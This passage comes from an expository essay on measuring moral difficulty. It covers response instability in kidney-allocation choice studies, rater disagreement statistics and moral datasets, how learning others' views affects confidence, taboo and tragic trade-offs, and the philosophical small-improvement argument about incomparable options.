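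Suppose Ruth gives a patient 0.10 points for each year of life gained, 0.60 for each dependent and 0.15 for each year on the waiting list. Ben gives 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05 for the same three features. Both ignore working hours and body weight. For Ruth, C scores 1.00 + 0.60 + 0.75 = 2.35 and D scores 2.00 + 0 + 0.45 = 2.45, so the difficulty is −0.10.

| | A or B: difficulty | A or B: predicted choice | C or D: difficulty | C or D: predicted choice |
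|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | −3.00 | A, 95% | −0.10 | D, 52% |
| Ben | −4.25 | A, 99% | −2.20 | D, 90% |

C and D are nearly tied for Ruth, but Ben finds the choice fairly clear. So anyone using this measure to split training data into easy and hard cases would have to decide whose difficulty to use.

On the disputed pairs in Study Two, people's answers were more stable when the two options' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This probably overstates the link, because Boerstler and colleagues fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. If someone keeps switching between C and D, the fitted weights will tend to give C and D similar scores.

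Many people also don't seem to add up points. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed 20 people and gave them a version of the choice between C and D, and 12 chose C. One participant found the choice very difficult and decided by years of life. Another thought the pros and cons canceled out and chose whoever had waited longer. Some treated having dependents as a yes-or-no matter, ignored small differences, or considered the waiting list only when the other facts were similar. A model with one fixed weight per fact can't properly represent these ways of deciding.

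Forcing people to choose can also distort the estimated weights. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes simulated people who had to pick an option even when they were conflicted or indifferent. The error in the weights was 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error, depending on how the simulated people picked.

### Facts that pull in opposite directions

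Keswani and colleagues ran a larger study with eight facts about each patient, and analyzed data from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They again repeated six pairs, twice per session. In two pairs, one fact favored one patient and seven favored the other. In another two, two facts favored each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four facts favored each patient.

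On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven facts favored one patient and one favored the other, and less consistent when two facts favored each, even though the patients differed on eight facts in the first case and only four in the second. So people seem to waver because the facts conflict, not because there are many differences to keep in mind.

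The same is true of choices that aren't moral. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, studied choices between gambles, delayed payments and goods with several features. People were 15 percentage points more likely to be inconsistent on repeated problems with the strongest trade-offs than on those with the weakest. How close the options were in value did not fully explain this. In Shubatt and Yang's model, how easily people can compare two options depends on the difference in their value divided by how dissimilar they are.

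Suppose that patient E is identical to D except that E would gain one year less. Ruth's scores for D and E differ by 0.10, as do her scores for C and D, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will be almost as likely to choose E as D. But E has no advantage over D, so Ruth would presumably choose D nearly every time. Similarly, McElfresh and colleagues found a strong preference for a patient who had just one fewer drink a week. The closeness of two patients' scores is therefore an incomplete measure of how likely people are to change their answer.

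Keswani and colleagues used a regression to relate stability to three things at once: the difficulty of the pair, how many facts a person relied on, and response time. They measured reliance on many facts by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *w* ln *w*,

where *w* is the share of a person's decision-making that depends on each fact. *H* is 0 for someone who uses a single fact, 0.69 for someone who uses two equally, and 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally. They rescaled response times so that each person's fastest answer counted as 0 and their slowest as 1.

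| | Change in stability per unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | −0.043 | About 12 points lower for Ruth on C and D than on A and B |
| Entropy | −0.117 | About 8 points lower for using two facts equally instead of one |
| Response time | −0.081 | About 8 points lower at a person's slowest than at their fastest |

The weights behind the difficulty scores came only from pairs that were not repeated, so this study avoids the circularity in the earlier one. But someone who answers at random will get weights close to zero, which makes every pair look difficult, and the little weight that remains will be scattered over many facts, which raises entropy. Both results may therefore partly reflect that some people answer erratically throughout. The regression gives each person their own baseline, which should help. Boerstler and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly by rescaling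 everyone's weights to the same overall size.

### Why people switch

Closeness explains where people switch better than it explains why. If C and D are almost tied for Ruth, a bad night's sleep, a lapse of attention or a new thought about dependents could each change her answer. All of these would affect close pairs first. Ruth might also be indifferent and pick whichever patient she happens to look at first, in which case, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, her view hasn't changed.

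Fatigue and simpler strategies are plausible because the sessions were repetitive. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that some people relied more and more on their most important fact. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Practice can help people choose consistently. In the experiments on choices under risk in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), most people made at most one mistaken choice by the fifth time they saw the same options. But simplifying can't explain much of the instability in the kidney study, because the people who simplified gave more stable answers.

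The 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, by contrast, kept relying on many facts and changed how much importance they gave to each. They also answered faster than people with unstable answers but steady models, which suggests that some of the 153 weren't paying much attention.

Some of the change looks like gradual drift. Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Momentary lapses wouldn't make agreement fall over time, because they are as likely one day as another. In Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two, models fitted to two sessions by the same person agreed on 80 percent of all possible pairs, only six points more than models of two different people. Much of the disagreement between a person's own two models came from the method, because 60 answers are too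 few to recover a rule exactly. Even when an artificial participant followed one fixed rule, the models agreed only 89 percent of the time.

People sometimes change their minds for a reason. While explaining their choices, four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their view of which facts matter. One had said that working hours shouldn't count, but then began to see them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

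Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that reasons explain most of the switches in their study. People who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reflection were not consistently more likely to switch. About 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. These people made 19 percent of the switches between the first two sessions, only slightly more than their share of the sample.

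Their other argument is that a reasoned change should last, but people who switched sides once had about five times the odds of switching again the next week. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because some people are close to indifferent and switch often, which raises the odds even if everyone else's changes are permanent. Combined with the overall rate of switching, the odds imply very roughly that a third of the people who switched went back a week later. If people's answers had varied randomly around a fixed tendency, about half would have gone back. So some of the switches were probably lasting changes, whether or not people had reasons for them.

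## What does disagreement between raters show?

Asking people the same question again is slow and expensive, and participants drop out. Most moral datasets instead contain one answer from each of several people, called raters, and a case counts as hard if their answers differ.

### Measuring disagreement

When a case has two possible answers, researchers can report the majority share, the proportion of raters who gave the more popular answer. They can also report entropy, which Keswani and colleagues used to measure how many facts a person relied on. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 if all raters agree and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. Entropy is most useful when there are more than two possible answers. For example, the majority share is 50 percent for both a 50–50–0 split and a 50–25–25 split, but the entropy is 1 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

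| Split | Entropy | Chance that two random raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 99–1 | 0.08 | 98% |
| 90–10 | 0.47 | 82% |
| 75–25 | 0.81 | 63% |
| 60–40 | 0.97 | 52% |
| 50–50 | 1.00 | 50% |

Raters sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For example, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three people read 100 everyday dilemmas and choose between two actions. Two of the raters agreed on 65 dilemmas. If each rater picked each option about half the time, they would agree on about 50 by chance, and kappa would be (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

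Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. If two raters each call 90 percent of actions acceptable, they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance. If they agree 85 percent of the time, kappa is only 0.17. A dataset of easy cases can therefore have a lower kappa than a dataset of hard ones.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters and, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes, calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters and calculates chance agreement from their pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works when raters skip some cases, and on an ordered scale it can give larger disagreements more weight.

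All three describe a whole set of cases, so they can't rank individual cases by difficulty. The majority share and entropy can, but they are crude with few raters. Three random raters will all agree about 28 percent of the time on a case that splits the population 60–40, and will disagree about 27 percent of the time on a case that splits it 90–10. So a dataset with three raters per case will mislabel many cases in both directions.

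### Firm camps and torn individuals

Suppose 60 percent of raters say that an action is acceptable. This split could arise because 60 percent are sure that it is acceptable and 40 percent are sure that it isn't, or because every rater is torn and would say yes with probability 0.6 each time they were asked. More raters would give a better estimate of the split, but couldn't show which explanation is right.

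| | Firm camps | Torn individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 60% | 60% |
| Two different people agree | 52% | 52% |
| The same person gives the same answer twice | Nearly 100% | 52% |

A torn person says yes both times with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and no both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and so gives the same answer twice 52 percent of the time. The two populations differ only in this last row.

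In real populations, disagreement usually comes partly from people wavering and partly from stable differences between them, and a retest gives a rough estimate of each share. If people's answers vary around a fixed tendency, the rate at which two people disagree equals the rate at which one person's answers differ between tests, plus an amount due to stable differences between people. In the choice between kidney patients C and D, two people would disagree about 50 percent of the time, and one person's answers differed about 20 percent of the time. So about two fifths of the disagreement came from wavering and three fifths from stable differences.

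Asking each person once about many similar cases can also help. If the same people keep taking the same side, they probably belong to a camp. If everyone is equally torn about every case, a person's answer to one case doesn't help predict their answer to the next.

### Disagreement in moral datasets

Some datasets sort cases by difficulty without measuring whether people disagree about them. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built the MoralChoice dataset to survey language models about both clear and ambiguous situations. It has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to help one's terminally ill mother die. Three raters judged whether one action in each low-ambiguity scenario was clearly preferable. All three gave the same answer about 90 percent of the time, and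 the researchers removed scenarios that most raters found ambiguous.

The high-ambiguity scenarios are ambiguous mainly because Scherrer and colleagues designed them that way. They wrote 100 by hand, had a language model generate more, and removed the ones that seemed too clear. Raters labeled which moral rules each action broke, but did not say which action was better. In one published example, the choice is whether to pay a friend for a final paper, and most people would presumably say no. The situation descriptions also average 36 words, against 15 in the low-ambiguity set, so comparing response times between the sets would partly measure reading time.

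NormLens, a dataset from the same year, does use measured disagreement. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed each picture and proposed action to five raters, who judged whether the action was wrong, okay or impossible. Other workers checked the raters' explanations, and the researchers discarded answers whose explanations were implausible. The remaining raters were unanimous on 934 situations and gave two different answers to 1,049. Another 230, about 10 percent of the total, received all three answers, and the researchers left them out of their evaluation of models.

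Much of this disagreement isn't clearly moral. Of the 1,049 situations with two different answers, only 322 divided raters between "wrong" and "okay". In the other 727, some raters thought the action was impossible, which is a disagreement about what the picture shows or what someone could do there. Anyone who used all 1,049 situations as morally hard cases would mostly be testing something other than moral judgment.

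The raters in Shafiei and colleagues' study answered several questions about the same dilemmas, so their answers show which questions divided them. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a close friend, also a teacher, bullying students and must decide whether to report it. The raters said what the teacher should do, read about the bad consequences of each option, and then answered again. They also judged whether the text described the friend as good, bad or neutral, and which option would be better for the friend.

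| Question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| What should be done, from the dilemma alone? | 0.32 |
| What should be done, given the consequences? | 0.36 |
| Is the person described as good, bad or neutral? | 0.71 |
| Which option is better for that person? | 0.92 |

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the low agreement in the first two rows, because agreement in the last row is near-perfect. The raters evidently read the dilemmas and understood who would benefit. Telling them the consequences barely increased agreement, which suggests that they weren't disagreeing mainly because they expected different things to happen. This evidence is weaker, because the same people had already answered and may have wanted to stick to their answers.

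Raters can disagree this much on questions that aren't moral. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports kappas of 0.31 to 0.41 between pairs of raters who judged whether one sentence follows from another. So low agreement alone doesn't show that a disagreement is about values.

Some newer datasets record how raters split instead of reducing their answers to one label. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the share of people who find an action acceptable with how often a model rates it acceptable. Models tend to differ most from people where people disagree with each other, according to *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026).

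### Predicting disagreement

If a model could predict which cases will divide people, researchers could spend their money on extra raters for those cases. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict disagreement about arguments on controversial topics. Raters had to say which values each argument appeals to. One argument was that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One rater might connect this with equal opportunities for everyone, and another with achievement and personal security.

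The researchers used labels for eight values from the four raters who had labeled the most arguments in common. A label counted as subjective if at least one rater differed from the others. They either predicted each rater's answer and checked whether the predictions differed, or trained a model directly to recognize arguments that divide raters. They scored both approaches with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that were correct with the share of relevant cases the model found.

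| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Predict each rater's answer, then compare | 0.25–0.36 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |
| Predict disagreement directly | 0.65–0.80 |

Predicting each rater's judgment may work badly because a mistake about any one of them can create or hide a disagreement. The comparison also somewhat favors the direct method, because the researchers could balance only that method's training data with paraphrased examples.

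Even the best result doesn't show that a model can identify morally hard cases, because two people can disagree about which value an argument appeals to and still agree about whether the argument is good. Homayounirad and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be noise, in which case the model has partly learned which arguments raters label carelessly.

### What happens when people learn that others disagree

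The raters in these datasets answered without being told how others had answered. Outside experiments, people often have some idea of what others think, and this can affect their answers and their confidence. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault.

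They chose 135 dilemmas with at least 50 verdicts each, for a total of 54,827 verdicts. They deliberately overrepresented closely divided posts, and in 105 of the 135 dilemmas the minority side received between 30 and 50 percent of the verdicts. A language model classified the comment accompanying each verdict by how certain the commenter sounded. Its classifications agreed fairly well with those of experts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78).

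When the minority was smaller than about 30 percent, the majority usually sounded more certain. This fits Koriat and Adiv's finding that people who hold the popular view are more confident. Near an even split, either side could be more certain. In an example from Chen and colleagues, 48 percent of commenters say the poster was at fault, and 88 percent of that group are certain. The other 52 percent say the poster was not at fault, but only 65 percent of them are certain. If only the certain comments counted, the minority would win by 42 percent of all commenters to 34 percent. So in close cases, counting only confident people can change which label is treated as right.

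In the experiment, 2,159 online participants each judged two dilemmas, giving a verdict and rating their confidence on a four-point scale. Depending on their randomly assigned group, they then saw how the Reddit verdicts were divided, how certain each side was, both, or neither. The last group chose a topic label for the dilemma instead. Everyone then gave their verdict and confidence again. Chen and colleagues call a judgment weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident, and strengthened if they kept their verdict and became more confident. The strengthening figures leave out people who started with the highest confidence rating.

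| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How divided others were | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Participants' judgments weakened three times as often when they saw how divided others were, though they received no new facts or arguments. The effect was concentrated among people who learned they were in the minority. Their judgments weakened 27.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.9 percent for people in the majority. Many judgments also strengthened, more often among people who learned most others agreed with them. The totals would probably differ if fewer of the dilemmas had divided people almost evenly.

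When participants saw only how certain each side was, 18.5 percent of judgments weakened if the other side was more certain, and 5.3 percent if it wasn't. When they also saw how many people were on each side, the other side's certainty no longer had a clear effect of its own, but judgments still tended to weaken less when the participant's own side was more certain. Among participants in the majority, 4.0 percent of judgments weakened if their side was at least as certain as the other, and 11.7 percent if it was less certain. Among those in the minority, the figures were 18.1 and 20.3 percent, which did not differ significantly.

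In their written explanations, some participants said the division itself had affected them. One wrote that the nearly even split "leaves me a little uncertain either way". Others said they don't let other people's opinions sway them. Chen and colleagues take no position on whether people should update this way, and point out that a confident group may have good reasons or share a mistake. They measured responses only immediately afterwards, so the changes may not last.

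The experiment shows that disagreement can cause low confidence. If raters know how others answered, a case may show both disagreement and low confidence simply because it is controversial, so the two no longer provide separate evidence that it is hard. Researchers should therefore collect answers and confidence ratings before raters see anyone else's.

### Separating the sources of disagreement

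Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a useful way to organize the possible causes. In the simplest version of their model, the label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

Here μ is the true label, β is error due to the item (for example, because the text is ambiguous), ρ is a rater's stable tendency, and σ is variation from one occasion to another. Estimating σ separately requires repeated answers. Applying the framework to judgments about whether one sentence follows from another produced evidence of all these components.

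A stable difference between raters can come from a difference in knowledge rather than values. Chew and colleagues imagine asking two people twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. One has medical training and says yes both times, and the other says no both times. They would look firmly divided on the retest, but only because one of them knows something the other doesn't.

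Researchers can identify disagreements about facts by asking factual questions alongside the moral one. For example, they might ask raters of the bullying dilemma how likely the bullying is to continue if nobody reports it. If raters who give different verdicts also make different predictions, and their verdicts converge once the experimenter specifies what will happen, the disagreement was mostly factual.

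When people accept the same facts and understand the question in the same way, we would expect any remaining disagreement to be about values. Researchers can look for more direct evidence of such disagreement in the reasons raters give and in whether the same people agree with each other on related cases. The statistical model in *NUTMEG* (2025) uses patterns of answers to distinguish groups with consistently different views from raters who are incompetent or send spam. But these groups may not match familiar demographic categories. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that differences in labels may depend more on how individuals react to particular items than on the raters' characteristics or the items alone.

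Reasons are worth collecting even when everyone agrees, because raters who agree for different reasons may disagree about a slightly different case. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons for 500 moral questions from people and language models. The verdicts often matched, but considerations such as harm, promises and desert carried different weight in the people's reasons than in the models'.

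Unclear instructions are easier to test for, because researchers can change the wording or the scale and see whether agreement improves. Chen and colleagues used two scales when they had people rate how certain Reddit commenters sounded. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.58 with a five-point scale and 0.69 with a four-point scale, although the comments were no clearer. For a moral question, researchers could test whether raters disagree because some take "acceptable" to mean "permitted" and others take it to mean "good".

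Check questions usually expose careless raters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study in which people compared pairs of AI responses. The study included some identical pairs to catch inattentive raters and repeated other pairs later in reverse order. Ratings of the repeated pairs changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. But different raters' judgments of meaning correlated only moderately (0.445), so carelessness can't explain much of that disagreement.

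The pattern of errors can help too. In a set of political texts in Setswana, raters often confused "negative" with "neutral", which *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) attributes to the indirect way people express criticism in such texts. This was the most common confusion in every batch. In later batches, raters confused all the labels with one another more often, which looks more like labeling without paying attention.

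### Error or legitimate plurality?

Machine learning researchers have long assumed that each example has one true label, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes. On this view, when raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates both the true labels and each rater's reliability. It starts with a provisional label for each item, calculates how often each rater disagrees with these labels, then updates the labels by giving more weight to the more reliable raters. It repeats these steps until the labels stop changing. A later model, GLAD, also estimates how difficult each item is.

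This works well if raters are trying to find the same answer and sometimes slip, but badly if they are split into camps with firm views. Suppose three of five raters always think a lie to spare someone's feelings is acceptable, and the other two always think it is wrong. The model will score the two as unreliable judges of such lies, and may then give them less weight on questions where they are as careful as anyone. The dissenters may be mistaken, but the model's only evidence for this is that they are outnumbered.

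Other researchers think much disagreement is legitimate. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. Variation can come from an ambiguous item, an unsure rater, genuine disagreement, or several options being correct. For moral questions, Homayounirad and colleagues cite value pluralism, the view that there are many real values, which people can reasonably rank differently.

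Treating every answer as a legitimate perspective suits some moral disagreements better than others. Two people who rank honesty and kindness differently may both be reasonable, but someone who misread the dilemma has made a mistake. This approach would also count random answers from a rater who wasn't paying attention. Even a group of raters who are well informed and hold their view firmly can still be wrong.

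Chew and colleagues allow for both views. In one version of their model, each item has a single true label, and in another, each person can have their own. They also propose a test of which version better describes a set of answers. The test can show whether people behave as if they have different standards, but not whether those standards are equally good, which is a moral question. Datasets should keep each rater's answers, because if they record only the majority label, nobody can later check whether the minority was careless, misinformed or had a different view.

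## Is a hard case hard to work out, a clash of values, or without an answer?

Slow answers, low confidence, wavering and disagreement can each occur because a question is hard to work out, because it involves a clash of values, or because it has no determinate answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give people more time, tell them more about the case, describe it more simply, or make one option slightly better, and then see whether the question gets easier.

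### What each explanation predicts

The predictions in the table assume that people already know the main facts.

| Change | Cognitive difficulty | Value conflict | Indeterminacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time | More people find the right answer, so they agree more | People may make up their minds, but not all in the same way | People may make up their minds, but there is no right answer to find |
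| More information | The case gets harder, because there is more to work through | Little changes | Little changes |
| A simpler description | The case gets easier | Little changes, as long as the conflicting considerations remain | Little changes |
| A slight improvement to one option | People may still be unable to tell which option is better | The improvement settles the matter if the two sides balanced exactly | The improvement often settles nothing |

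Arranging kidney swaps among forty patients and their relatives clearly belongs in the first column. A computer program or a good diagram would make that problem much easier. These tools would be little help to someone choosing between patients C and D, because ten facts in a small table are already easy to read.

Some of the evidence so far fits value conflict better than cognitive difficulty. People wavered more when choosing between kidney patients if the facts favored different patients than if the patients simply differed in more ways. Telling raters the consequences of each option barely increased their agreement about everyday dilemmas. People who had to wait before answering sacrificial dilemmas gave much the same answers as people who had to hurry, though a delay in an online survey is a poor substitute for long reflection.

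Value conflict and indeterminacy are harder to tell apart. Their columns differ clearly only in the bottom row, where indeterminacy looks a lot like cognitive difficulty.

### Tragic and taboo trade-offs

When values conflict, people sometimes refuse to weigh them. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied this refusal in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, using the idea of a sacred value. A community treats such a value as infinitely important and won't compare it with ordinary goods such as money. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other.

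In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages a hospital's resources. In the tragic version, Robert has one liver and must choose between Johnny, who is five, and an equally sick boy of six. In the taboo version, Robert can pay $1 million for Johnny's transplant or spend the money on better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. Participants then read either that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, or that he found it very difficult and needed a lot of time and thought. The table shows participants' average outrage at the decision on a scale from 1 to 7.

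| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

In the top row, Robert does what most people think is right, but participants were almost two points more outraged if he had to think about it first. In the tragic version they were more outraged if he decided quickly, whichever boy he saved. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that thinking for a long time about a tragic choice shows respect for what is at stake, while doing so about a taboo one shows a willingness to put a price on a life.

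Tetlock and colleagues did not time their participants, so the experiment shows how people judge a slow decision, not how long they take to decide. It also can't show whether participants were reacting to the slowness or the difficulty, because the story always changed both together. But if people know that hesitating over a taboo trade-off looks bad, they may answer quickly for that reason, and take longer over a tragic trade-off to show that they take it seriously. Response time would then partly measure what people think a decent person would do.

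Hanselmann and Tanner propose in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make a decision feel easier, because someone who treats a value as absolute has nothing to weigh. In their two experiments, felt difficulty and negative emotion followed different patterns across taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs, so a choice can be upsetting without feeling hard to make.

A taboo can also hide a real conflict. Spending $1 million on better equipment and better doctors might save more children than one transplant would. Someone who immediately chooses Johnny may never consider those children. A researcher who saw only the quick and confident answer would class this as an easy case, although there are serious reasons against choosing Johnny.

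Groups differ in what they consider taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and about trading things such as organs, votes and adoption rights. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were much more outraged by the second kind. Libertarians hardly minded either kind. Libertarians and socialists might therefore both find a question about selling kidneys easy, but give opposite answers.

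### Regret after the best choice

Someone who has found the best answer to a value conflict may still feel that something is wrong. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that this feeling can be appropriate, and that it shows how moral conflicts differ from conflicts between beliefs.

Suppose someone believes that a shop opens at nine and that it opens an hour after the bank, then learns that the bank also opens at nine. At least one of the beliefs about the shop must be false, and once the person finds out which, they drop it and have no reason to miss it. Conflicting desires are different because a person can still have a desire after deciding against it. Someone who wants to live near their parents and also wants a job abroad can choose the job and still want to be near their parents.

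Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. His best-known example is Agamemnon, who in Greek legend sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon might believe that he acted for the best and still lie awake regretting it. On Williams's view, this regret need not be a sign of confusion or doubt about the decision, because the duty he failed to meet was real and the stronger duty did not cancel it. Philosophers call what is left over moral residue.

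This view seems to lead to a contradiction. If Agamemnon ought to spare his daughter and ought to sail, then it seems he ought to do both. But he can't do both, and many philosophers hold that nobody ought to do what is impossible. Williams kept the two duties and rejected the step that combines them. On his view, it can be true that someone ought to do each of two things but false that they ought to do both.

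Regret alone doesn't prove that Williams is right. A driver who hits a child through no fault of their own will feel terrible, and most of us would think less of one who didn't, but the driver broke no duty. Agamemnon's regret might likewise be a decent person's reaction to a terrible loss. Still, Agamemnon's case shows that a choice can leave someone torn even if there is a best option and they know which it is. Lasting discomfort is therefore weak evidence that a question has no answer.

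Regret might help to distinguish cognitive difficulty from the other two, though. People who solve a hard arithmetic problem don't regret rejecting the wrong answers. If participants want to apologize to the person they decided against, or make it up to them, the case probably involved more than a difficult calculation. But regret can't distinguish value conflict from indeterminacy, because someone who had to choose between two patients with no reason to favor either might feel just as bad about the one who died.

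### Compromises between lives

Most sacrificial dilemmas don't allow a compromise. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, you either push the man or you don't. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, wrote a dilemma that does allow one. Country A is certain to win a war against country B, but bombing civilians would make B surrender sooner, so fewer soldiers would die. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A drops no bombs, and almost none will die if A kills 4 million civilians. A can also choose something in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

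Guzmán and colleagues asked 1,745 American adults what felt morally right in 21 versions of this dilemma with different numbers. Each participant answered all 21 twice, and the two rounds differed in whether the civilians had supported the war or whether the soldiers had volunteered. Seventy-one percent chose a compromise at least once, killing some civilians but fewer than it would take to save the most lives.

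The researchers used the generalized axiom of revealed preference to test whether these compromises were consistent. Economists use this axiom to check whether all of a person's choices could come from a single ranking of the options. For two of the 21 versions, the table shows the number of soldiers saved, in millions, for each number of civilians spared.

| Civilians spared | None | 1 million | 2 million | 3 million |
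|---|---|---|---|---|
| First war | 7 | 3 | 0 | not available |
| Second war | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose that in the first war Ana spares 1 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers, when she could have spared no civilians and saved 7 million soldiers. She must think her choice is at least as good as that alternative, and therefore better than sparing no civilians and saving only 6 million soldiers. But in the second war, she spares no civilians and saves 6 million soldiers, when she could have spared 1 million civilians and saved 4 million soldiers. That alternative is better than her outcome in the first war, so her second choice implies the opposite ranking, and no single ranking can explain both choices.

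Contradictions can also run through a chain of several choices, and a participant could commit up to 152 of them across the 21 versions. When neither side had wanted the war, 71 percent of participants committed none. Among those who made compromises, 59 percent committed none, and 92 percent committed seven or fewer. Simulated participants who chose at random had a median of 61 contradictions. The median was 45 for simulated participants who responded to the numbers as real participants did on average, but whose choice in each version was independent of their other choices.

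Guzmán and colleagues designed the test to challenge Greene's dual-process theory. Greene replied that the theory allows for compromises, and Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that it can't explain compromises that are also consistent. The results also bear on whether conflicting values can be compared. If civilians' lives couldn't be compared with soldiers' lives, no compromise would be better or worse than any other. People who saw the choice that way and picked a compromise arbitrarily each time would often contradict themselves, as the simulated participants did. Most real participants didn't, so it seems wrong to assume that conflicting values can never be compared.

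One objection is that a person can pass the test without weighing anything. Someone who always spares half of the civilians will save half of the soldiers, and apart from rounding errors, these choices never contradict one another. This rule also casts doubt on Guzmán and colleagues' argument that consistent compromises can't come from conscious reasoning because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. A person following the rule doesn't need to remember any earlier answers.

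On average, however, participants did more than split the difference. They seem to have responded to considerations that matter morally. In the formula that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers, the share of soldiers saved rises from about 49 percent when each civilian death saves 1.5 soldiers to about 69 percent when it saves 3.5. The weight on civilians' lives was 0.61 out of 1 when neither side had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

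The results are still compatible with some indeterminacy. The options were a million lives apart, so the test could easily miss a narrow range in which a participant had no view about which balance was better. Consistency also shows only that a person has a stable ranking. Two participants could both be perfectly consistent and still put different weights on civilians' lives, and the test can't show whether either of them is right.

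### The small-improvement argument

The main philosophical argument that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equal, relies on small improvements. Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974, and Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later used versions of it. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) illustrates it with a choice between careers in law and philosophy. It also applies to kidney patients C and D. D would gain 20 years of life from the transplant, while C would gain 10 but has a dependent and has waited longer.

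1. Suppose that neither C nor D has a better claim to the kidney than the other.
2. Now imagine a patient D+, who is exactly like D but would gain 20 years and one month. D+ has a slightly better claim than D.
3. One extra month doesn't seem to settle the choice between D+ and C, so D+ doesn't have a better claim than C.
4. If C and D had equal claims, anyone with a better claim than D would also have a better claim than C. D+ has a better claim than D but not than C, so C and D do not have equal claims.

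It follows that D's claim is neither better nor worse than C's, nor equal to it. Weights are different, because if two bags of flour balance exactly, adding a spoonful to one tips the scale.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the judgments in steps 1 to 3. The table lists four ways to understand the case. The first rejects the argument, the next two accept it, and the last holds that some of its premises are not strictly true.

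| View | Is it true that D has the better claim? | Can the two claims be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden answer | Yes or no, but we don't know which | Yes |
| Incomparability (Raz) | No | No |
| Parity (Chang) | No | Yes, they are on a par |
| Vagueness (Broome) | Neither true nor false | It is vague how they compare |

Only the last view is indeterminacy in the strict sense. Raz and Chang think it is a fact about how C and D compare that neither has the better claim and the claims aren't equal. But the last three views all imply that no comparison of the claims picks out one patient as the right choice.

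#### A hidden answer

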